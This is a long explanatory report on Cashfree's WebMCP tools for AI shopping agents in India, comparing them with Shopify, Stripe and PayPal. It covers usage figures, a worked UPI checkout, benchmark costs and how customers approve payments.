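Much of the disagreement is about whether tools reuse the controls that people have or bypass them. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) cites the draft's documentation, where an example `addToCart` tool contacts the shop's server directly without using the page. A shop could offer that tool and never discover that its "Add to cart" button doesn't work with a keyboard. The article suggests requiring each JavaScript tool to correspond to a real, accessible control. It also accepts that labels describe controls better than whole tasks. For example,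 a page can label a date box and a passenger counter, but not the request "book Berlin to Amsterdam in August".

Apple's argument is a good reason to keep the human page working, but a weaker reason to avoid tools altogether. A checkout could have both properly labelled buttons and WebMCP tools, though a company with limited time might maintain only the tools.

The TAG hasn't settled the question. In interim comments in October, it recognised that WebMCP could make agents faster and less error-prone, but warned of a "web for agents" that people could no longer use in the normal way. Some members wanted the marked-up form version finished before the JavaScript version shipped. The TAG also suggested a different name, such as "Tools", because WebMCP has little to do with MCP as a protocol. Some participants aren't neutral. Marcos Cáceres, one of the TAG's most critical reviewers, contributed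 to WebKit's position, and Farolino works for the company behind Chrome.

### How widely websites use it

Farolino gave the TAG the most detailed usage figures on 6 August. Websites in Chrome's trial had registered tools about 172 million times through JavaScript and about 20,000 times through marked-up forms. He took this as a sign that developers much prefer JavaScript.

These figures do not show how often agents used the tools. A page normally registers its tools whenever somebody opens it, whether or not an agent is there. If 1,000 people open a shop page with five tools, that would add 5,000 registrations. A few large websites could also account for most of the total, so the gap between JavaScript and forms may reflect their choices more than those of developers in general.

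The figure for forms is also uncertain. According to the minutes of a TAG call that week, Farolino put it at "a couple million", a hundred times the written figure, though the minute-taker missed part of the sentence. The written figure is probably more reliable.

Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (1 December 2026) describes a growing number of web developers adopting WebMCP. Shopify, Stripe and PayPal are all working on it, which gives agent developers more reason to support WebMCP than Cashfree's checkout alone would.

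### Who could use it in India

Most online shoppers in India use a phone, and many use a shop's app instead of its website. WebMCP support is currently strongest on computers, because ChatGPT's announced support is for its desktop app.

Chrome on Android is the most promising way to reach a larger audience. Chromium included Android in the trial from the start, so Cashfree's payment page can register its tools there. In May, Google announced that Gemini in Chrome would come to Android in June, along with auto browse, which carries out tasks on websites for the user. The announcement did not include a date for auto browse in India. If auto browse launches there and Gemini calls WebMCP tools, customers could use Checkout for Agents without installing another assistant.

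iPhone owners are unlikely to benefit soon. Apple generally requires browsers on the iPhone to use WebKit, so its opposition affects Chrome there as well as Safari.

Shopping apps are harder to reach because an agent in Chrome can't see a purchase made inside a separate app. Some apps show their payment page in WebView, an Android component that displays web pages inside an app, and Chromium's trial also covers WebView. Cashfree's page could therefore register its tools inside a shopping app, but the app would still need an agent to call them.

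Business Standard did not report whether Instinct and Grok Bot, the personal agents it named, can call WebMCP tools, which depends on how they browse. A personal agent that controls a recent version of Chrome could use Chrome's developer tools to list and call a page's WebMCP tools. Cloudflare's Browser Run, a service that runs Chrome on remote servers, also has experimental support, according to W3C minutes from May. In both cases, the agent's developer has to add this support to the agent. An agent that works only from screenshots would click through Cashfree's new checkout as it did before.

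## What happens during a Cashfree checkout

On Cashfree's payment page, an agent can read the order and bring up the payment, which the customer then approves with a UPI PIN. Cashfree describes only these steps on its product page. Neither that page nor Business Standard's launch report lists Cashfree's tools or the inputs they accept, so the steps in between are inferred from how WebMCP and hosted payment pages normally work.

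Cashfree gives more detail about Cashfree Here, its product for payments inside a chat. Its documentation lists a tool called `CardPaymentTool`, which needs the logged-in customer's ID to fetch their saved cards. The WebMCP tools aren't secret either, because the payment page has to give their names and descriptions to any agent that opens it. A developer could create a test order, open the page in a version of Chrome that supports WebMCP and read the list. But Cashfree can change the list at any time, and few small merchants would think to check what agents can do on their payment page.

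### A ₹1,200 order, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a ₹1,200 backpack from a small online shop that uses Cashfree's hosted checkout. The agent works in a browser that supports WebMCP, such as the one in ChatGPT's desktop app. The order would probably go like this:

| What happens | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The browser opens Cashfree's payment page | The shop | Normal for a hosted checkout |
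| The agent gets the page's list of tools | The browser | Inferred from WebMCP |
| The agent reads the order | The agent | Cashfree describes it |
| The agent selects UPI | The agent | Inferred from the launch report |
| The agent brings up the payment | The agent | Cashfree describes it |
| The customer approves with a UPI PIN | The customer | Cashfree describes it |
| The agent learns whether the payment worked | The agent | Inferred from WebMCP |

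Cashfree's tools aren't available on the shop's website, so the agent first has to find the backpack and add it to the cart there. Unless the shop has its own tools, the agent has to click through pages designed for people. If it can't use the "Add to cart" button, it won't reach the checkout, which is the part Cashfree has made easier.

When the agent goes to pay, the browser moves to Cashfree's page, and the agent gets a new list of tools.

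The agent should read the order even if it already knows the price of the backpack. AI Engineer, summarising a 2026 conference talk by Stripe's Steve Kaliski, notes that finding a product does not establish the final amount to pay. The backpack might cost ₹1,200 on the product page and ₹1,280 with delivery. A careful agent would compare the total on Cashfree's page with the amount the customer agreed to, and check with the customer if the two differed. The agent presumably can't change the total, because the shop's server set it.

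Kaliski also said in the talk that a familiar-looking page doesn't prove who the merchant is. The origin the browser reports for each tool identifies Cashfree but not the shop, so the agent also needs the shop's name in the order details.

Next, the agent has to choose UPI from the payment methods on the page. Business Standard mentions that an agent must work out how to select a method on an ordinary payment page, which suggests that Cashfree has a tool for this. It could be a separate tool, or the method could be an input to the tool that brings up the payment. The agent may have to ask the customer which method they prefer.

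On a computer, the checkout page usually shows a QR code for a UPI payment, which the customer scans with the UPI app on their phone. On a phone, the page can open the app directly. If the agent's browser runs on a remote server, the customer can't see the page, so the agent would have to pass the code on, for example by showing it in the chat. These codes normally expire after a few minutes, so the agent should make sure the customer is available before it calls the tool.

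Cashfree promises that card details never reach the AI model. It makes this promise for its agent products in general, as it did for Cashfree Here, but doesn't explain how this would work on the hosted page, where a browser's built-in agent may receive a screenshot of whatever the customer sees. UPI avoids the problem because the customer enters the PIN in a separate app.

The customer's UPI app now shows the payee and the amount, ₹1,200, and the customer enters the PIN. Cashfree says these payments go through the same fraud and risk checks as any others. It also promises that in its agent products the AI "cannot start, change, or confirm a payment on its own". Here "start" can only mean moving the money, since bringing up the payment is the agent's job. The promise also can't mean that customers approve every payment when it happens, because the same product page advertises other services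 in which an agent pays later within limits the customer has set. With Checkout for Agents, customers do approve each payment when it happens, at least when paying by UPI.

Finally, the payment page normally sends the browser back to the shop, which shows a confirmation. On Shopify's stores, a tool call returns an empty result if the browser moves to another page before the tool replies. If this happened on Cashfree's page, an agent might conclude that the payment had failed and request it again. The customer would then see a second request on their phone and could pay twice by entering their PIN again. It would be safer for the agent to read the shop's confirmation page before retrying.

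### Which merchants get it without changing their code

The backpack shop doesn't have to do anything to get the tools, because they are part of the payment page's code, which the customer's browser downloads from Cashfree. The shop's server creates orders exactly as before.

The same arrangement gives merchants the feature without their choosing it, and Cashfree's product page doesn't mention a way to turn it off. Some merchants may want one. A shop selling limited-edition trainers, for example, might prefer to keep agents out so that more customers get a chance to buy a pair. Removing the tools wouldn't help much, though, since agents could still click through the page.

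A shop that displays Cashfree's page in a frame on its own website may not get the tools automatically, because the browser requires the shop's permission before an embedded page can register them. Payment companies often supply a script that creates the frame, and Cashfree could add the permission to such a script so that the shop would still have nothing to do. Cashfree mentions only its hosted checkout, so merchants with an embedded one would need to test whether it works for agents.

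Shops that have built their own payment form would have to write the tools themselves, register their own domain for the browser trial and keep the tools working whenever the form changed. This could be reasonable for a large retailer with its own developers, but a small shop would probably find it easier to switch to the hosted page.

When a shop sells through an app, whether an agent can use the WebMCP tools depends on how the app takes payment. If the app opens Cashfree's page in the phone's browser, an agent in that browser could use the tools as it would on any website. If the page opens inside the app, the app needs an agent that can call the tools. If the app draws its own payment screen, there is no web page on which to register them.

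### How merchants can tell that an agent was involved

The mark that identifies an agent's actions to merchants probably depends on the kind of tool. For a marked-up form, it is the flag that the browser attaches to the submission. A JavaScript tool doesn't need a flag because its execute function runs only when called through WebMCP, so the page can record the call and link it to the order.

In both cases, the information first reaches Cashfree's page, and the merchant sees it only if Cashfree passes it on. Cashfree hasn't explained whether the information appears as a label in the merchant's dashboard or in the payment notification it sends to the merchant's server. A label would be enough for a merchant who wants to know how many orders involved agents. A merchant who wants to handle those orders differently, for example by checking the delivery address with the customer before dispatch,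 would need the information in the notification.

The mark misses any agent that clicks through the page without calling a tool, such as one that works only from screenshots. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT may also use ordinary browser functions when a page doesn't have a suitable tool. Payments made with these agents look the same to the merchant as payments customers make themselves.

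Merchants should therefore treat the number of marked payments as a minimum and be careful when comparing success rates. Agents that click instead of using the tools count as ordinary customers, so if they often get stuck, ordinary customers will look less likely to pay than they really are.

Cashfree must have another way of recognising at least some agents, because its figures for the growth in agent traffic start before its WebMCP tools existed. It hasn't said how, but it may have used the names that browsers send with their requests, or patterns in how visitors behave.

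The mark also doesn't show how much the agent did. If an agent spent an hour comparing backpacks and filled the cart, but the customer took over at the payment page, the payment would have no mark. Another agent's tool call could be enough to mark a payment even if the agent only read the total aloud to a customer who had chosen everything.

A tool call also doesn't prove which company's agent made it. The caller might not be an AI model at all, since an ordinary browser extension or test script can call the same tools. Shopify handles identity separately by asking agents to use Web Bot Auth, which identifies an agent's operator through a digital signature on its web requests. Cashfree doesn't mention a similar requirement.

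Merchants disagree about how much this matters. On 21 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's complaints was that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Shopify announced a partnership with Muse on the same day Amazon began blocking it. Walmart wanted orders from Muse, but in October its website was still blocking the agent by asking visitors to press a button to prove they were human.

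Cashfree could have a similar problem if its fraud checks treat an agent's behaviour as suspicious. When the same checks apply to everyone, a system designed to detect bots may reject an agent that is doing what its customer asked. A tool call could help show that the agent is following the intended route, though a fraudster's program could make the same call. Cashfree hasn't said whether its fraud checks take tool calls into account.

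### A fully documented example from Shopify

Shopify, which runs the websites and checkouts of online shops, has published much more about its tools than Cashfree has. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* lists 17 of them, covering everything from searching for a product to looking up past orders. Five work on the checkout page, as Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* explains:

| Tool | What it does |
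|---|---|
| `get_checkout` | Reads the checkout, or the receipt after the purchase |
| `update_checkout` | Changes contact details, delivery, discount codes, extra required fields and payment |
| `complete_checkout` | Places the order after the customer confirms it |
| `navigate_checkout` | Moves between the steps of a three-page checkout |
| `navigate_to_storefront` | Leaves the checkout and returns to the shop |

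Suppose the backpack shop used Shopify's checkout and the customer wanted the backpack delivered to their office. The agent would call the shop website's `proceed_to_checkout` tool, which checks that the cart isn't empty and opens the checkout. The agent would then get the new list of tools and call `get_checkout` to read the order.

To change the address, the agent would call `update_checkout`. Shopify runs the same checks as if the customer had typed the address, and the new address appears on the page the customer sees. The agent can also use this tool to supply information that only some orders need, such as the personal customs code for a delivery to South Korea.

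The agent can't use `update_checkout` to add a second backpack, because the tool ignores changes to the items. The agent would have to return to the shop and change the cart. This simplifies the final step, since the agent can't quietly swap products after the customer has reached the checkout.

Each time the agent reads or changes the checkout, Shopify returns the checkout's current status. `incomplete` means something is missing, `requires_escalation` means the customer has to step in, and `ready_for_complete` means the order is ready to place. An agent clicking through an ordinary page would have to work out the status from error messages and greyed-out buttons.

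According to McSaveney, the agent can't enter a new card, but it can use one the customer has already saved with Shop Pay, Shopify's payment wallet. For a guest, the agent can enter a billing address, and the guest then chooses the payment method. If the bank asks for further proof of identity, the customer has to provide it on the page. The agent then gets the list of tools again and calls `get_checkout` to find out what happened.

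Before calling `complete_checkout`, the agent must show the customer the order and total and get permission to place the order. This is an instruction to the agent's developer. For a customer with a saved card, this step seems to be the main protection against an unwanted order unless the bank also asks for proof of identity. An agent that mistook "that looks good" for permission to buy could place the order. With UPI on Cashfree's page, the same mistake would only bring up a payment that the customer could ignore.

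Shopify's checkout tools don't cover business-to-business orders, embedded checkouts, checkouts inside mobile apps or orders that include another shop's goods. McSaveney adds that shops with the older three-page checkout get the tools only when the customer uses Shop Pay. Shopify tells agents to let the customer finish the purchase when the tools are missing, and not to get around a tool by clicking the page's controls. An agent's developer could ignore either instruction.

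Like Cashfree, Shopify turned on the checkout tools without asking merchants to configure anything, and McSaveney found no documented way to turn those tools off. Merchants whose storefront uses Hydrogen, Shopify's system for custom websites, can disable the storefront tools with one setting.

### What Shopify learned from using the tools

Shopify's December engineering post describes three ways it supports for an agent to shop. The agent can contact the shop's server directly, show part of the shop inside its own app, or work in a real browser session alongside the customer, which Shopify calls co-browsing. WebMCP is for co-browsing, which Shopify considers particularly important because the customer still visits the merchant's website and sees its branding.

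However, Shopify's documentation page recommends its MCP server to most developers of shopping agents, and suggests WebMCP only when the agent is already working in the customer's browser. The server is easier for developers because it doesn't depend on an open page, but merchants may prefer WebMCP for the reason given in Shopify's post.

Shopify also argues that ordinary browser automation is a poor fit for checkouts that require the customer's explicit consent. An agent clicking through a page may not recognise which button needs a human decision, whereas a tool can return a message that the customer has to step in. Shopify expects structured tools to help smaller AI models as well, including some that could run on the customer's device, because the model doesn't have to interpret a complicated page. In Shopify's own test, the tools were faster, cheaper and more reliable than clicking.

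The tools have changed quickly. Shopify listed ten when they reached its storefronts in August. Since then it has added the checkout tools and replaced `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` with `ask_business`, which answers questions about things like returns and opening hours. An agent that reads the list of tools on every visit can handle a new name, but a developer who had written the old name into an agent's code would have to update it.

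Browser changes can also break an agent's tool calls. In Chrome 153, a program that calls a tool must send the inputs as JSON text, and the call fails if it sends an ordinary JavaScript object instead. The earlier `executeTool` example uses an object, so it would fail in that version. Chrome planned to accept objects from version 155 and phase out the text format, so an agent that works in one version may need changes for the next.

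Because the agent and the customer share one browser tab, they can also interfere with each other. Suppose the agent reads a cart containing a backpack, and the customer then adds a water bottle. Shopify's `update_cart` tool replaces the whole cart with the agent's list, so an update based on the old cart would remove the bottle. To prevent this, the tool makes no changes if the customer has altered the cart since the agent last read it, and instead returns the current cart to the agent. But if the agent reads the cart correctly and then sends a list with only the new item, the tool will still remove everything else.

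A shop's existing features can also cause problems for agents. Shopify's cart tools trigger the same functions as the buttons on the page, so a shop that opens a panel of extra offers whenever somebody adds a product will also open it for an agent. McSaveney recommends that shops test their newsletter pop-ups and age checks, since an agent may ignore them or get stuck. Other companies' apps can add steps to the checkout, and Shopify leaves those steps to the customer.

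Cashfree avoids some of these problems by starting later in the purchase. Its page doesn't need tools for searching a catalogue or editing a cart, and the order's total should already be final. But the shop's website still has to work well enough for agents to reach Cashfree's page. A shop that used Shopify for its website and Cashfree for payments could in principle offer agents tools from both companies during one purchase.

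### How Stripe and PayPal compare

Stripe and PayPal have different ideas about where the agent's work should start and stop.

Stripe, an American payments company, put WebMCP on Stripe Checkout, its ready-made payment page, which makes it the closest of the three to Cashfree's design. Mecozzi and Kaliski introduced the feature on 22 September to speed up purchases by browser agents. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* doesn't list the tools, but it names Muse and Instinct as browser agents that merchants can allow to buy from the page. Being able to buy there doesn't prove that an agent uses WebMCP, but if Instinct, which also has users in India, can call Stripe's tools, it could presumably learn to call Cashfree's.

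Stripe also says that agents using WebMCP get through its checkout without a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, 98 per cent of the time. This deals with the problem Walmart had with Muse. Cashfree hasn't published a similar figure.

Customers can approve an agent's purchases through Link, Stripe's payment wallet. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments* explains that the customer first gives the agent access to Link, and the agent can then submit spending requests. For payments without a checkout page, Stripe offers a credential that works only for a particular seller, amount and period, so a thief could do less damage with it than with a card number.

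PayPal's version starts much earlier in the purchase. It covers merchants that use Store Sync, PayPal's service for selling through AI assistants, and lets the agent search for products, fill the cart and start the checkout. The customer then signs in to PayPal, chooses or confirms how to pay, reviews the purchase and approves it. The feature is optional for merchants. PayPal is adding the tools through the software merchants already use to put PayPal on their websites, and expects merchants to need little or no development work. PayPal didn't name the tools in its announcement, but it reports that an agent needed only three tool calls to buy a gift card in a test shop.

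PayPal made the feature optional, which gives merchants time to test it but means fewer shops will have it at first. Cashfree's approach makes more sense for a tool that handles only the last part of a purchase, because each merchant has less to configure. The case for an off switch is stronger when an agent can search a shop's catalogue and change the cart, because those actions affect how the shop presents and sells its goods.

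The four designs compare as follows:

| Company | Merchants covered | What the agent can do | Published tools | When the customer steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashfree | Those using its hosted checkout, by default | Read the order and bring up the payment | None named on its product page | Approves with a UPI PIN |
| Stripe | Those using Stripe Checkout | Work through the payment page | None named on its product page | Reviews and approves the purchase when paying with Link |
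| Shopify | Shops with an eligible checkout, by default | Search, fill the cart, change delivery, apply discounts and place the order | 17, including five for the checkout page | Gives permission to place the order and completes any bank check |
| PayPal | Store Sync merchants that choose it | Search, fill the cart and start the checkout | None named in its announcement | Signs in, confirms how to pay and approves the purchase |

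## What the defined actions save in time and cost

Defined actions save time and model tokens because the agent doesn't have to study the page again after every click. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell payments or WebMCP services, and the savings depend heavily on which clicking agent they compared against. On a short payment page, Cashfree's claimed 40 per cent cut in model tokens would probably save one to three US cents.

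### How browser automation uses model tokens

An agent without tools operates a page in a repeating cycle, which AI Engineer divides into observing, reasoning and acting. If the agent wanted to pay for a ₹1,200 backpack by UPI, the cycle might go like this:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the payment page or extracts the page's structure as text.
2. The model reads this along with the customer's request, and chooses one action, such as clicking "UPI".
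3. The browser clicks, and the page opens its UPI section.
4. The software captures the changed page, and the model chooses again.

Microsoft describes this as the dominant design for web agents, though some newer agents run a short script at each step instead of making a single click. The text version of a page is often its accessibility tree, an outline of the text, buttons and fields that browsers produce for screen readers. The University of Mannheim's *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* describes a shopping agent that uses only this outline, because adding screenshots had made earlier results worse.

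Each cycle uses input and output tokens, and the model has to process the page again even if only one line has changed. Screenshots also count as input. Many agents include a record of earlier steps in the input too, so later cycles tend to cost more.

If each cycle on the payment page used 3,000 model tokens and the agent needed ten cycles to bring up the UPI request, the checkout would use 30,000 tokens. If tools reduced this to six cycles of the same size, the total would be 18,000, which is the 40 per cent cut that Cashfree describes. A WebMCP call can return much less data than a whole page, but the model also has to read the list of tools, and the browser may still send it a screenshot.

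Input tokens make up most of the cost. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) reports an experiment with simulated shops in which an agent reading ordinary pages averaged 23 steps and about 241,000 tokens per task. Its output averaged no more than 25,000 tokens with any model tested.

### Where agents get stuck

Payment menus are difficult for agents because they hide most of their options until someone opens them. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), agents had to list the services a studio offered on a booking website. Agents working from screenshots failed in all 15 attempts, typically after using more than 85,000 model tokens. An agent reading the page's structure succeeded in all six of its attempts, using about 3,900 tokens. The services were probably in a drop-down menu, whose options are present in the page's code but not in a screenshot. A checkout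 that lists banks in the same kind of menu could cause the same problem.

Payment companies often embed the card form in a frame from another origin, so an agent reading the main page's structure may find only an empty box where the form should be. An agent using screenshots can see the fields but has to work out where to click. Some of this difficulty is intentional, as with Cashfree's sealed-off card frame.

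CAPTCHAs and other bot checks can stop an agent completely. *Web Bench*, a 2025 test by the browser-agent company Skyvern, traced failures to blocked websites, CAPTCHAs and logins that recognised the agent as a bot. Skyvern concluded that the browser setup behind an agent matters as much as the agent itself. WebMCP can't help if the website blocks the agent before the page loads, because the agent never receives the list of tools.

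### What the payment companies measured

Business Standard's launch report doesn't name the agent or model behind Cashfree's 40 per cent estimate, or say whether the estimate came from a test. It also doesn't specify whether the checkout ends when the UPI request appears or when the agent has confirmed the payment. The figure is plausible, but a customer can't use it to predict the saving for a particular agent.

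Stripe advertises "39% faster checkout" for agents that use WebMCP on its payment page. This could mean a 39 per cent cut in time or a 39 per cent increase in speed. A 60-second checkout would take about 37 seconds in the first case and about 43 in the second. The product page gives neither the original time nor the number of checkouts.

Stripe's 98 per cent rate of checkouts without a CAPTCHA also needs a baseline. WebMCP makes a large difference if agents that click through the page avoid a CAPTCHA 70 per cent of the time, but very little if they avoid one 96 per cent of the time. Stripe can also influence the rate through its fraud rules, for example by trusting visitors who use the tools. That would still help the customer, but the improvement would come from the rule change, and Stripe could in principle extend the same trust to other agents it recognises.

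Shopify published the most informative figures of the three. In its checkout benchmark, an attempt took 10.3 seconds with WebMCP and 27.4 seconds with browser automation, and the WebMCP attempts cost 58 per cent less. All 60 WebMCP attempts succeeded, as did 56 of the 60 using browser automation. Shopify doesn't name the model or describe the order in its engineering post, which links to a separate article on X about the test.

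The time saved, 17 seconds or 62 per cent, is unlikely to be due to chance, although a slow clicking agent could exaggerate it.

The difference in success rates is much less certain. If both methods had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 12 per cent of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. Researchers commonly look for a figure below 5 per cent, which two more failures by the clicking agent would have produced. Shopify's result is consistent with tools being more reliable, but 60 attempts per method are too few to be sure.

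Customers may also notice a smaller speedup than the benchmark measured. With UPI, the customer still has to pick up a phone, check the amount and enter a PIN. If this took 20 seconds, Shopify's times would become about 30 and 47 seconds, and the saving would fall from 62 to 36 per cent. The faster checkout saves customers even less waiting if they do something else while the agent works.

### What larger tests found

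nekuda ran the largest of these WebMCP tests in August 2026, with 2,352 attempts at 49 tasks on eight websites. It compared five methods that used WebMCP with five that read or clicked through pages, using models from several companies. WebMCP succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, while the other types of agent managed between 84 and 94 per cent. nekuda has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the time, cost and success rate for each task, including those where WebMCP did badly.

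In the test, the saving in model tokens depended heavily on the baseline. WebMCP used roughly 76 per cent fewer tokens than an agent that read only the accessibility tree, and roughly 92 per cent fewer than Browser Use, an agent that by default reads both the page's structure and a screenshot at every step. Cashfree's 40 per cent is well below both figures, possibly because a hosted payment page takes few steps. In nekuda's results, WebMCP's advantage in model tokens grew from about 6 times on tasks of one or two steps to 15 times on transactions of eight to 15 steps.

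In one ticket registration task, the agent had to register two people for a workshop, and all 48 attempts succeeded. With a GPT model, the WebMCP agent typically took 10 seconds, used about 4,300 tokens and cost 0.9 US cents. An agent using a GPT model and screenshots took 47 seconds, used about 37,600 tokens and cost 9.9 cents.

However, WebMCP agents failed all 21 attempts at the one task that required a full shop checkout, while the browser methods succeeded in 14 of 27. The task was to buy a black T-shirt as a guest, using a London address and the shop's test payment method. The same shop's tools had worked every time for adding a T-shirt to the cart. Since WebMCP failed at the checkout with every method and model, the most likely cause is a missing or broken tool.

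The failed WebMCP attempts were also quick and cheap, typically taking 12 to 23 seconds, compared with 83 to 159 seconds for the browser methods. A low average cost can therefore include orders that never went through. Cost per completed order would be a better measure for a checkout because it includes the money spent on failures.

Academic researchers have tested similar ideas with other kinds of tools. Steiner and colleagues, at the University of Mannheim, gave agents the same tasks using either ordinary web pages or tools on each shop's MCP server. These were not WebMCP tools, but the agent could likewise call an action instead of clicking. Their results for filling carts and checking out were as follows, with web pages first and tools second:

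| Model | Model tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 124,782 / 45,714 | $0.27 / $0.09 | 79 s / 13 s | 100% / 73% |
| GPT-5 | 182,320 / 193,062 | $0.35 / $0.28 | 395 s / 88 s | 67% / 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 149,165 / 289,448 | $0.05 / $0.08 | 153 s / 160 s | 53% / 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 196,076 / 182,728 | $0.71 / $0.56 | 189 s / 40 s | 87% / 93% |

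Averaged over the four models, tools cut the time by 63 per cent and the cost by 27 per cent, but increased the number of model tokens by 9 per cent. Providers charge different prices for input and output tokens. GPT-5, for example, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The agents using web pages generated more output, so they could cost more even when they used fewer tokens in total.

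Steiner and colleagues attribute part of the difference in model tokens to looking up products. To put an item in the cart, an agent had to find the shop's identifier for it, often by running several searches and reading the results. An agent on Cashfree's payment page doesn't need to do this, since the order already exists. The test used 2025 models, which are well behind current ones, so success rates would probably be higher today with both methods.

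Tools can make an agent less efficient. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested three systems on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic test websites, and found that agents generally used more tokens when given tools. The increase was largest for a system with a huge tool library, because the model has to read about tools before it can choose one. The only system that took fewer steps had just a few tools per website. Cashfree's payment page should also save agents steps if its list of tools is short.

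Using fewer model tokens doesn't always save time either. *webMCP*, a 2025 proposal separate from WebMCP despite the shared name, adds structured descriptions to web pages. In a shopping test, it cut model tokens by 79 per cent and the task ran 13 per cent faster. In a simple login test, it cut tokens by 54 per cent, but the login took 20 per cent longer. Response times also depend on factors other than input length, such as how much the model writes and how busy the provider's servers are.

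### What the saving is worth

The price of a model token varies between AI models. In nekuda's August results, dividing the typical cost of a task by its typical number of model tokens gives roughly $0.80 to $2.30 per million tokens for the browser methods. This rate combines input and output tokens and includes any discounts in nekuda's costs.

In the earlier example, the checkout used 30,000 model tokens and Cashfree's 40 per cent cut saved 12,000. At nekuda's rates:

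- 12,000 × $0.80 ÷ 1,000,000 = about 1.0 cent
- 12,000 × $2.30 ÷ 1,000,000 = about 2.8 cents

At ₹90 to the dollar, this saving would be between ₹0.90 and ₹2.50 on a ₹1,200 backpack. Few customers would choose a shop to save that much. Agent makers have a stronger reason to care, because a company whose agents made a million such purchases a month would save roughly $10,000 to $28,000.

The saving is also a smaller share of the whole shopping trip. If the payment page accounts for a fifth of the work, the full task uses 150,000 tokens, and saving 12,000 of them reduces the total by 8 per cent. A customer whose plan has a fixed monthly allowance would then be able to make about nine more purchases for every 100.

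A longer or more awkward checkout would increase the saving. In nekuda's T-shirt purchase, which also included choosing the product and entering the address, the browser methods used about 90,000 to 327,000 model tokens. Cutting 200,000 tokens by 40 per cent would save 6 to 18 cents. But Cashfree's tools cover only the payment page, so they couldn't reduce most of the work in a purchase like that.

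Falling prices would shrink these savings, and so would caching, in which a provider charges less for input that the model has recently processed. A clicking agent resends much of the same material at every step, so it may benefit more from caching than an agent that makes a few short tool calls. Steiner and colleagues did not use caching in their test, so their results may overstate what using the web pages would cost in practice.

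Developers can also cut costs by having an agent work out how to do a task once and save the steps as a reusable script, as in a system Microsoft describes. Working out and saving the steps with GPT-5.4 cost $2.37 per task on average. Many merchants share Cashfree's payment page, so one script might work for all of them, and spread over 1,000 purchases, that cost would be about a quarter of a cent each. However, Cashfree could break the script by redesigning the page, whereas with WebMCP it can update the tools itself when it changes the page.

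### Whether merchants will lose fewer orders

Cashfree goes too far when it says on its product page, *agentic payments*, that orders an agent starts will "end in a payment, not a dropped session". An agent getting stuck is only one reason for a lost order. The customer may also reject the final price, miss the UPI request or have too little money in their account. Tools on the payment page don't prevent any of these, or help an agent that never gets past the cart.

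Cashfree's more cautious claim at the launch, that agents will abandon fewer orders, is plausible. But merchants would have kept some of the orders that the tools save anyway, because a customer who is watching when an agent gets stuck can often finish the payment by hand.

The number of extra orders also depends on how many customers use agents. Suppose a shop has 10,000 checkouts a month, agents handle 100 of them, and the tools raise the agents' completion rate from 90 to 93 per cent. The shop gains three orders, worth ₹3,600 if each is for a ₹1,200 backpack. This is still worthwhile for a merchant who didn't have to do anything to get the feature, but it would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in monthly sales.

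Cashfree could test the claim by offering the tools on a random half of visits to its payment page and comparing the share of agents' orders that end in a successful payment in each half. If the true success rates were 90 and 93 per cent, about 1,350 agent orders in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Cashfree has more than 800,000 merchants, so it could probably collect that many orders quickly, even if agents are still rare.

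For a fair comparison, Cashfree would have to identify agents the same way in both halves. It couldn't identify them by their tool calls, because the half without tools wouldn't have any. It would also have to include agents that were offered the tools but ignored them, since leaving them out could keep only the more capable agents and make the tools look better.

Cashfree should count each order once, even if the agent tried to pay several times, and record whether the agent or the customer finished the checkout. It should also report duplicate payments, cancellations and refunds. Reaching the payment request faster doesn't help the merchant if the agent orders the wrong backpack and the customer later returns it.

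## How the customer approves the payment

A customer who pays by UPI approves the payment in an app on their phone, using a PIN that the agent doesn't need and normally can't see. Approval is less separate from the agent in card payments, because the customer may type a one-time code into the page where the agent is working. The Reserve Bank of India requires a check such as a PIN or one-time code for most digital payments, but it also allows some payments that the customer has authorised in advance. Cashfree sells products for both kinds of payment.

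### Approving a UPI payment

After the agent brings up the payment for the ₹1,200 backpack, Cashfree has to get the request to the customer's UPI app. It can show a QR code or open the app directly. Cashfree's documentation also describes UPI Collect, in which the customer types in their UPI ID, an address such as `name@bank`, and the request arrives in their app.

Collect would suit an agent whose browser runs on a remote server, since nobody has to scan anything. But it lets a fraudster send a payment request to anyone whose UPI ID they know. UPI no longer allows collect requests between individuals, and Cashfree's documentation describes new restrictions on merchants too, introduced because of rising fraud.

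The QR code holds a short link, which for the backpack might look like this:

```
upi://pay?pa=backpackshop@examplebank&pn=Backpack%20Shop&am=1200.00&cu=INR&tr=ORDER4821
```

The link gives the payee's UPI ID, the payee's name, the amount, the currency and an order reference. The payment then goes like this:

1. The customer's UPI app reads the link and shows the payee and the amount.
2. The customer chooses a bank account and enters the UPI PIN. The PIN screen is software from the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), and it encrypts the PIN before it leaves the phone.
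3. The app sends the payment to NPCI, which passes it to the customer's bank.
4. The bank checks the PIN and the balance, and takes ₹1,200 from the account.
5. NPCI has the payee's bank add the money to the account that receives it.
6. The customer's app and Cashfree both get a confirmation, and the payment page shows that the payment succeeded.

The bank relies on the phone as well as the PIN, because the customer registered that phone when setting up the app. Some apps also accept a fingerprint or face check. Cashfree mentioned this option for UPI when it launched Agentic Payments in 2025.

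An agent in a browser can see the QR code and, later, the result, but not the UPI app, the PIN or the customer's bank balance. For comparison, Cashfree has published the inputs for the tools in Cashfree Here. One of them, `UpiTool`, accepts only the payment session ID and, optionally, the customer's preferred app, so an agent couldn't submit a PIN through it even if it knew the PIN.

This separation is weaker if the agent controls the customer's phone. A personal agent with permission to read the screen and tap on it might be able to open the UPI app itself. PIN screens usually block screenshots, but this doesn't protect a customer who has told the agent their PIN.

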